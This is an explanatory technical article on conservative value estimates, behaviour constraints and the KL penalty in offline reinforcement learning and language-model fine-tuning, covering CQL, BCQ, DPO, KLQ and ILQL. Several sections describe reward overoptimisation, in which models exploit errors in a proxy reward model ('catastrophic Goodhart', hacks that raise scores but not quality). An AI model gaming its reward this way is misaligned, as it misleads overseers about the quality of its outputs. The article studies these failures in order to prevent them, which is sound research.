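# Conservative Value Estimates and Behaviour Constraints in Language-Model Fine-Tuning

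## What do conservative values and behaviour constraints do, and why would a language model need them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Usually the program acts, receives a reward, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead gets a fixed record of earlier decisions and their outcomes, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a company's logged customer chats, and has to work out a better policy (a way of choosing actions) from that record alone. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of this setting to limited coverage, meaning that the record contains only some of the possible actions, and to the mismatch between the record and the policy one would like to learn.

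A program that learns from recorded data can do better than the record only by departing from it, and its estimates are based on the least evidence where it departs. Researchers have two main defences. Conservatism lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover, and a behaviour constraint keeps the trained policy close to the one that produced the data. Researchers now also use both to fine-tune large language models, the neural networks that generate text for chatbots. Fine-tuning often optimises an estimate of response quality learned from a limited set of human judgements. A model trained hard enough against that estimate can find responses that the estimate rates far too highly. How well the two methods fit this problem depends on details of both fine-tuning and the field they came from.

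### Values, backups and overestimation

A *state* is the situation in which the program must choose an action, and a *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. Rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them, so most methods estimate values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, gives the standard definitions. The V-value of a state is the expected total of future rewards from that state onward under a given policy, and the Q-value is the same total after taking a particular action first. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards.

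Q-learning, the classic method, estimates Q-values by repeating one update, the Bellman backup. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate towards

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 3. With γ = 0.9, the backup sets the first action's value to 2.7. If the true value of that best action is 1, the 2.7 is also wrong, and the error carries into any backup that uses it. Actor-critic methods train a separate policy (the actor) to pick actions that score highly under the value estimate (the critic). Their backup averages over the actor's choices without an explicit maximum, but the maximisation still happens in the actor's training.

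That maximum tends to be too high even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a state has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The backup uses the largest of the ten estimates, which averages about 1.54. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated this set-up and found that the bias grows with the number of actions. For 50,000 actions, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model, the same calculation gives about 4.2. Real errors are not independent, but the bias can arise without independence. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also proved that if m actions share one true value and the errors sum to zero with mean square C, the largest estimate exceeds that value by at least √(C/(m−1)), which is a third for ten actions and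 C = 1.

On Atari games, the same researchers compared a deep Q-network's value estimates with the returns it went on to earn. The estimates ended up consistently too high, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimates, scores fell as overestimation began. Their fix, Double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to value it. This helps with errors that the two sets do not share, but it cannot supply information about actions missing from the recorded data.

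*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the error in a value network's estimates for state-action pairs unlike anything in its data. This error can be arbitrarily large. The paper lists three causes. Data near the pair may be missing. The recorded transitions may misrepresent what usually follows an action. Training also weights errors by how often a pair occurs in the data, which differs from how often the new policy will choose it.

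Their experiments used a simulated one-legged robot and a standard actor-critic algorithm. In the most informative one, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them generated that data by acting in the simulator. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, the learner received a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon preferred non-expert actions, whose values it had extrapolated upwards, and never learned the task.

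Extrapolation errors are not necessarily overestimates, but maximisation selects the ones that are. An agent that can act in its environment corrects an overestimate by trying the action, getting a poor reward and lowering the estimate. An offline learner never gets that correction, and the backup spreads the error to earlier states. More data of the same kind does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce learning curves for a simulated running robot. The return rises and then collapses whatever the size of the dataset, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

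### Behaviour constraints: BCQ and BRAC

There are three kinds of remedy. Behaviour constraints restrict the policy, and value penalties lower the value estimates. Methods of the third kind, the best known of which is implicit Q-learning, learn only from actions in the data, so they never query the value of an action outside it.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to imitate the data, draws candidate actions from it, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version that is simpler and closer to the language case because it assumes a finite list of actions. It keeps an action only if its estimated probability under the behaviour policy, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeds a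 threshold. If three actions have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02 and the threshold is 0.3, the rule excludes the third action however high its Q-value. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning at a threshold of 0 and imitation at a threshold of 1.

On Atari data from one partly trained player, this version beat the other offline methods in the comparison and did at least as well as that player did without its exploratory noise. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the result to robust imitation and acknowledge that only matching the source of the data is often unsatisfactory.

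Where BCQ filters, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC) charges a price. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract β · D(π, π_b), where π_b is the behaviour policy, D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and β sets the strength. The subtraction can go into the actor's training alone. It can also go into the values:

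V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ · [ r_t − β · D(π(·|s_t), π_b(·|s_t)) ].

The second placement also penalises the policy for actions that lead to states where it would later have to depart from the data.

BRAC was mainly a way to test which parts of earlier methods mattered. On four simulated robots, simple variants did about as well as elaborate ones. An earlier method called BEAR adjusted its penalty weight automatically to keep the policy within a set distance of the data, but the weight kept rising throughout training, which means the policy was almost never within the limit. A fixed weight worked slightly better. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recounts that none of three distance measures, KL divergence (the average log-ratio between two distributions) and two alternatives, was consistently better than the others.

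Pulling a policy towards the whole distribution of the data can keep it partly random for no good reason. Levine and colleagues consider a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random. Its data cover everything, so offline learning should be easy. But a policy that always takes the best of ten actions has a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3, from the uniform one, and a tight constraint forbids it. A limit on *support*, meaning the set of actions to which the behaviour policy gives non-negligible probability, would allow this policy while still excluding unseen actions. BCQ's filter comes close to such a limit, unlike the KL penalty that became the usual choice for language models.

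### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and change the values. The commonest version of conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the Q-function on this loss, averaged over the dataset:

α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ · [ Q(s, a_data) − target ]²

Here a_data is the recorded action and the target is the Bellman backup. The squared term is the ordinary value-learning loss, and the bracket after α is the conservative penalty. The log-sum-exp part of the penalty is a soft version of the maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the highest current values most, while the subtracted part raises the value of the recorded action.

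In a simple numerical example, the actions are tokens, the words or word pieces from which a language model builds text. The token in the data has a Q-value of 1.0, and two unseen tokens have 0.5 and 2.0. Exponentiating these values and dividing by the total gives shares of 0.23, 0.14 and 0.63. The gradient of the penalty for each token is its share, minus 1 for the recorded token, which gives about −0.77, +0.14 and +0.63. Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so with α = 1, a step size of 1 and values that can change independently, the penalty alone changes the values to 1.77, 0.36 and 1.37. The unseen token that had the highest value now ranks below the recorded one. In a real network the values share parameters, and the squared term pulls the recorded token's value back towards its target.

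The CQL penalty equals the negative log-probability of the recorded token under a softmax of the Q-values. This is the ordinary next-token training loss with Q-values in place of the network's raw scores. For tokens, CQL therefore combines value learning with imitation, and α sets the weight of the imitation term.

The method is named for its lower bounds, which people often think are stronger than they are. Kumar and colleagues prove one for a version of the loss that only pushes values down. If α is large enough, every estimated Q-value in the recorded states is at or below the true one. Adding the term that raises the values of recorded actions removes this pointwise guarantee, and frequent actions can end up overrated. The remaining guarantee is that the policy's expected Q-value in each recorded state is at or below its true value, provided that α is large enough and the penalty lowers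 the values of the policy's own actions. The log-sum-exp version instead weights the penalty by a softmax of the Q-values, so its bound also requires the policy to stay close to that softmax, which in practice means changing slowly.

Being a lower bound does not make the estimates accurate, because a function that predicts very low values everywhere is also a lower bound. The theorem requires an α that depends on constants practitioners do not know, so they tune it. The derivation also assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in every recorded state, which will matter for text.

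A further result shows that the two defences are less separate than their names suggest. Maximising CQL's values amounts to maximising return on the recorded data minus a penalty proportional to

Σₐ π(a|s) · [ π(a|s) / π_b(a|s) − 1 ],

which is the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy and the behaviour policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts the same fact in terms of values: without approximation error, this divergence measures the underestimate, which vanishes when the two policies agree. A conservative value penalty is thus a behaviour constraint in disguise, with a harsher measure of distance. Suppose the data favour one action by 99 to 1 and the trained policy splits evenly between the two. The KL divergence is about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24.

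In the experiments, CQL's advantage depended heavily on the data. On recordings from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier methods. On mixtures, it could do much better. With random and expert data for the one-legged robot, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert level, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 11.1. One would expect a pull towards the average behaviour to hurt on mixed data. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance also fell on two such mixtures as the random share grew.

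Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, think a lower bound is the wrong goal because worst-case estimates can be excessively pessimistic and reduce average performance. They start from a prior belief that actions are poor, update it with the data, and choose the action with the best average value under the updated belief. They also distinguish how common an action is in the data from how well its value is known, two ideas that the field tends to merge. An action can be common and still have an unknown value, for instance because the recordings stop before its consequences appear, and in that case staying close to the data gives no protection.

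### Text generation as a decision problem

Applying these methods to a language model requires defining the states and actions, and there are two standard ways to do so.

In the token-level formulation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The language model is already a policy, since it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. As Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) describe in *Q-SFT*, choosing a token appends it to the text deterministically until the model ends its turn. In a conversation, the other party then replies, and that reply is the only part of the transition that has to be predicted.

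In the response-level formulation, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. The episode ends after the model receives one reward for that action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) notes that most classical work on training from human preferences uses this formulation.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the token-level and response-level formulations are equivalent for a single exchange without discounting. The reward for the whole response becomes a reward at the final token, with no reward before it, and the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences. The algorithms still differ, because a token-level learner has to carry one final reward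 back through hundreds of steps. Brown and colleagues consider plain one-step backups unsuitable for that reason. A response-level learner has no next state, so it needs no backup and errors cannot build up from step to step. It still has to maximise over noisy estimates, and this problem if anything gets worse, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens.

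CQL's theory also fits text poorly at the token level. A robot may pass through similar states thousands of times, but a text prefix longer than a few dozen tokens usually occurs only once in a dataset. The data then show only one next token for that prefix, so the observed behaviour policy gives every other token a probability of zero, which violates the assumption behind CQL's lower bound. CQL's penalty can still be useful on text, but any estimate for the other tokens comes from the network's generalisation across prefixes, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

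### From human preferences to a reward

Nobody can write down a reward function for good answers to questions, as they can for robots in a simulator. The usual substitute is a pipeline called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes its canonical form, which begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains a pretrained model to reproduce good example responses token by token, which is pure imitation in the terms used above. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and human or machine annotators rank them. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ to the same prompt x.

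A reward model r(x, y), usually another neural network, turns the pairs into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability of a preference to depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

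The last stage trains the language model to maximise its reward-model score minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from a frozen reference model π_ref, typically the SFT model. The established algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), alternates between sampling new responses from the current policy and updating the policy on their scores.

This stage is online by the textbook definition because the policy generates fresh responses, which is the main difference from offline reinforcement learning. The reward model's data, however, is offline. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how reward models typically train on existing preference datasets and then supply the reward during the online phase. If the policy tries an overrated response, the reward model overrates it again, so the policy doesn't correct itself as an ordinary online learner would.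 Sampling more responses provides more information about the reward model, but not about what people would have thought of those responses.

Only new preference judgements can fix that. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF that collects fresh preferences on the current policy's responses and refits the reward during training. Without fresh preferences, the coverage of the original pairs limits what the method can learn. The terms "offline" and "online" can be confusing here, because *SharedRep-RLHF* and much of the RLHF literature use them to describe how the preference data arrive, whether or not the policy writes new responses during training.

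In other respects, the language setting is easier than robotics. The dynamics of appending a token are already known, which removes one of the three causes of extrapolation error as long as no other speaker joins in. BCQ and BRAC must estimate the behaviour policy by imitation, but a language model computes its own token probabilities, and multiplying them along a response gives π_ref(y|x) exactly. Averaging over all possible responses still requires sampling.

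However, the reference model may not be the behaviour policy. If the SFT model wrote the responses that annotators ranked, they are the same, and a penalty for moving away from π_ref keeps the policy near the reward model's data. But if other models or human writers produced the responses, the same penalty keeps the policy near a distribution on which the reward model may never have trained.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Language-model fine-tuning | Where the match fails |
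|---|---|---|
| State and action | Text so far and next token, or prompt and whole response | Long prefixes seldom repeat, so the data usually show one token per state |
| Unknown transitions, seen only in the log | Appending a token | Transitions are known, except for the other party's replies |
| Fixed log of actions and rewards | Preference pairs behind the reward model | Standard RLHF samples fresh responses; only the reward model's data are offline |
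| Observed reward | Bradley-Terry score | The score is itself an estimate, and only differences within a prompt have meaning |
| Overestimated Q-value of an unseen action | Overestimated reward of an out-of-distribution response | At the response level errors do not build up through backups, but fresh samples do not correct them either |
| Behaviour policy, estimated by imitation | Reference model | Its probabilities are exact, but it may not have produced the data |
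| Behaviour constraint (BCQ, BRAC) | KL penalty towards the reference model | It keeps the policy near the reward model's data only if the reference model resembles their source |
| Conservative value penalty (CQL) | Lowered token values or lowered reward estimates | The lower-bound theorem assumes coverage that text data lack |

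## How does the KL penalty constrain a language model, and where does it fail?

Like BRAC's penalty, the KL penalty in RLHF penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model but does not forbid anything the reference model could write. The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for diverging from a given prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a neural network they had pretrained to predict the next note of a melody. After pretraining, the network wrote dull, repetitive tunes. Some rules of composition could serve as a reward, but the rules were incomplete, and the researchers did not want reinforcement learning to overwrite what the network had learned from real songs. They therefore froze a copy of the network and maximised the reward minus the KL divergence from that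 copy.

The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. A second experiment, with molecules written as strings of characters, went less well. The penalised network produced more valid molecules, but they were simplistic and heavy in carbon, and their score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 although the reward included that score. Jaques and colleagues point out that carbon was already very likely under the pretrained network. The penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that already has high probability under the reference model.

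Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the KL penalty to offline reinforcement learning. Their dataset contained 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. The reward combined signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment and laughter, with points for asking questions. Plain Q-learning on this dataset produced a chatbot that asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, often with nonsense. With the KL penalty, the chatbots kept to realistic language and became more polite and cheerful. Crowd workers rated the chatbots on five qualities, each on a seven-point scale. The total scores were 14.0 to 14.7 for the KL-penalised models, 11.9 for plain Q-learning and 10.6 for a version of BCQ.

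The same study also tried pessimistic values, running the value network several times with random parts switched off and using the lowest resulting Q-value. Without the KL penalty, this did not improve the ratings, which were 11.1 with pessimistic values and 11.9 without them. The KL-penalised chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but users did not rate their quality any higher. So the penalty prevented damage, but the reward measured good conversation too poorly to improve the chatbots' quality ratings.

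### The objective and its exact solution

RLHF kept this objective and replaced the hand-written reward with a learned reward model r. Brown and colleagues credit the original pipeline for language models to Ziegler and colleagues. For a prompt x, the policy maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ), with y drawn from π.

The usual implementation computes the penalty for each token as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled receives a penalty of 0.07. The penalty is negative for a token that has become less likely, but its expected value when tokens are sampled from π is never negative.

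This objective has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β ].

Now define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

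The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^(1/β), but a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text because it sums over every possible response, so PPO and similar algorithms only approximate π*.

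The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty has a purpose even when the reward is perfect, because it keeps the model a distribution over plausible texts, updated by the reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would always give the single highest-scoring response. How much the variety is worth depends on what the model is for. If the model is a decision-maker that should always pick the best action, variety has no value in itself, and a better reward would make the penalty unnecessary. But staying near the prior is part of the goal if the model is meant to represent how people write, or if one doubts that the reward will ever be reliable.

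The Bayesian analogy is weak in one respect, because exp(r/β) uses the reward model's score without discounting it, and with the same β, whether a thousand comparisons support that score or none do. In ordinary inference, having little evidence gives a flat likelihood, which barely changes the prior.

### DPO and KLQ: reading the solution backwards

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

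The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log[ π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β · log[ π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the policy being trained for π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. It needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples, so it is fully offline. Its loss has no KL term, but the penalty is still present through β and the ratios to π_ref.

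KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the method that Brown and colleagues introduced, uses the same relation for single tokens. At the optimum, for a text so far s and a next token a,

Q(s, a) = β · log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + V(s).

A language model with an added output for V(s) is thus a Q-function, which avoids training one from scratch that would have to learn the language first. In KLQ, the policy starts as the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and all tokens in a given state start with the same Q-value. Training then fits Q to estimates of the penalised return by minimising squared error. These estimates blend the final score with value estimates at later tokens instead of using one-step backups. KLQ has no separate policy loss, since any change in Q changes the token probabilities.

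Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO, provided that each round of optimisation is exact. The modified PPO has the usual penalty for diverging from π_ref and a second penalty for diverging from the previous round's policy. If each KLQ round sets its targets a fraction η of the way from the current estimates to the new ones, the second penalty has strength β(1 − η)/η. All the experiments used η = 1, which makes this penalty zero. A small η, which Brown and colleagues call "conservative", only makes the steps smaller and does not push any value estimate down.

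In tests with a billion-parameter language model on summarising Reddit posts and writing single replies in a dialogue, KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO, both overall and for a given KL divergence. It did so with settings that others had tuned for PPO. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength, but on only 32 prompts per task, each judged in both orders. The experiments are small, so the preference for KLQ needs a larger test. Even if it holds, KLQ optimises the same objective as PPO against the same reward model, so problems that the KL penalty misses in PPO remain in KLQ.

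### An error that the penalty lets through

Training optimises the *proxy reward*, a score that should measure a response's quality, or *true reward*. Suppose the reference model gives a good response with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model wrongly gives the bad one a score of 3. The formula for π* gives the following results, with KL in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

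| Policy | Probability of the bad response | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 97% | 2.94 | 0.03 | 4.3 |

At β = 0.25 the policy maximises the objective, but almost all its answers are bad. This is reward overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, so a modest overestimate of the reward can outweigh the penalty on a very rare response. At β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.46 is enough to make a response a hundred times more likely relative to its rivals. A larger β gives more protection, but it also suppresses rare responses that really are better. If the score of 3 were correct, the policy at β = 1 would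 still give the better response only 7% of the time.

The objective does not distinguish these two cases, because the penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from the reward model's training data. Two responses that are equally likely under π_ref receive the same penalty even if annotators compared hundreds like the first and none like the second. The reward score does not separate them either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model outputs one number and no principled measure of its own uncertainty.

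### How the true reward falls as KL grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

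Gold scores first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)  PPO: d · (a − b · log d).

On the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more data gave higher peaks, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so a KL budget that suits one method is a poor guide to the right budget for another.

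Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy's proxy score at a given KL rose, but its gold score at the same KL did not measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warned that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the initial model even without an explicit penalty.

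They explained the shape of the curves by two kinds of error. Independent noise in the proxy makes gains look larger than they are. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both are normally distributed, only half of any rise in the proxy is real. This noise alone never makes the true reward fall. They attributed the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops holding.

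These experiments used GPT-3 models and their numbers are dated, but later work has reproduced the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve also fits DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore does not avoid the problem. Correcting for response length did not fix it either, and may have made it worse.

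Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a gap in the earlier results, which showed no clean relation between overoptimisation and the amount of preference data. They model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and prove that, after M comparisons and at a KL divergence of K, no policy can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

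where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have simple explanations. Spending K nats is roughly like picking the best of e^K samples, and the best of that many normal draws lies about σ√(2K) above the mean. The data set the other limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. A sensible KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats.

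A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew as the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy and noiseless labels. Plain log M fitted that case almost as well (0.990), but growth proportional to √M or M fitted badly. The pattern held for best-of-n and for π* itself, which Aouad and colleagues approximated by reweighting 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained no policies and used no human labels, so the rule for setting the budget still needs to be tested in real RLHF.

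*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings on the value of the penalty, despite the apparent conflict, because a penalty that works like early stopping will also beat training that runs too long. With a deliberately pessimistic reward model, policies did better without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty had been compensating for a fault in the proxy reward.

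### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

In all these experiments, a policy that stayed close enough to the reference model could not do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this safety depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus error. If the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference model, meaning that the probability of very high values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

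The construction moves a tiny amount of probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and a new policy produces such scores 1% of the time for t = 1,000. The average proxy reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000 and a frequency of 0.01%, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to about 0.0024 nats. Under an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), both policies would gain about 10 with a divergence of about 10 nats, so the construction would no longer give a large gain for a small divergence. In the heavy-tailed case, the sum Z(x) is infinite and the optimal policy π* does not exist.

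The theorem also applies to language models because appending tokens is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model can have an enormous proxy reward but almost the same true reward as the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound.

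The first theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would grow together under a fixed β. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the KL at a target, because a policy with a fixed KL gains more from worse hacks than from better answers. A bounded reward rules the problem out. A limit on response length technically does too, since a finite set of texts has a highest score, but that score could still be high enough to cause the same problem in practice.

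The evidence so far mostly suggests that real reward models do not meet the condition. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on text from a chat model but were ambiguous on random tokens, where the smaller model's scores looked normal. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add a large KL divergence, about 13 nats, and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But a search cannot cover all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

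If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why the gold scores reported by Gao and colleagues fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of true quality, because high-error responses may have features that make them worse. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and true quality stops improving however strong the selection. This seems to be the more common danger for current reward models, and theorems about tails don't rule it out.

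A stricter measure of distance is a possible remedy for heavy-tailed rewards. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, and order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is implicit in CQL. They prove that, for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. At order 2, the optimal policy weights responses in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a threshold, whereas under KL the weights grow exponentially with reward. Separate theoretical work on preference training from fixed data also finds KL too weak.

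Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially by raising the proxy's scores to powers as high as the tenth, which preserves their ranking. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards, the KL penalty gave unstable results, and a higher proxy reward no longer reliably meant a higher score from a stronger reward model. Penalties using higher-order Rényi divergences gave smoother curves and better agreement between the two scores. But all these runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also heavier, which may explain part of the improvement.

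## How are conservative token values learned from a fixed dataset?

Conservative value learning tries to identify responses whose rewards have little evidence behind them, which the KL penalty cannot do. It estimates the value of each possible next token and lowers the estimate for tokens that do not appear in the data. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). ILQL trains on a fixed collection of texts with rewards, such as dialogues that reached their goal or failed to, and generates no new text during training.

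### Backups that use only recorded tokens

ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021 for offline reinforcement learning in general. In an ordinary backup, extrapolation errors enter through the maximum over next actions. Implicit Q-learning replaces that maximum with a separate V-value fitted only to the Q-values of recorded actions.

A plain average of those Q-values would give the value of the behaviour policy, with no improvement on it. Implicit Q-learning therefore uses *expectile regression*, a lopsided form of least squares. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), it minimises

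|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if V is above the Q-value and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 both directions count equally and V is the mean. At τ = 0.9 an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, so V settles near the top of the recorded values.

Suppose the data contain four equally common actions in a state, with Q-values of 0, 0, 0 and 1. V is then 0.25 at τ = 0.5, 0.44 at τ = 0.7, 0.75 at τ = 0.9 and 0.97 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action without using the value of any unrecorded one.

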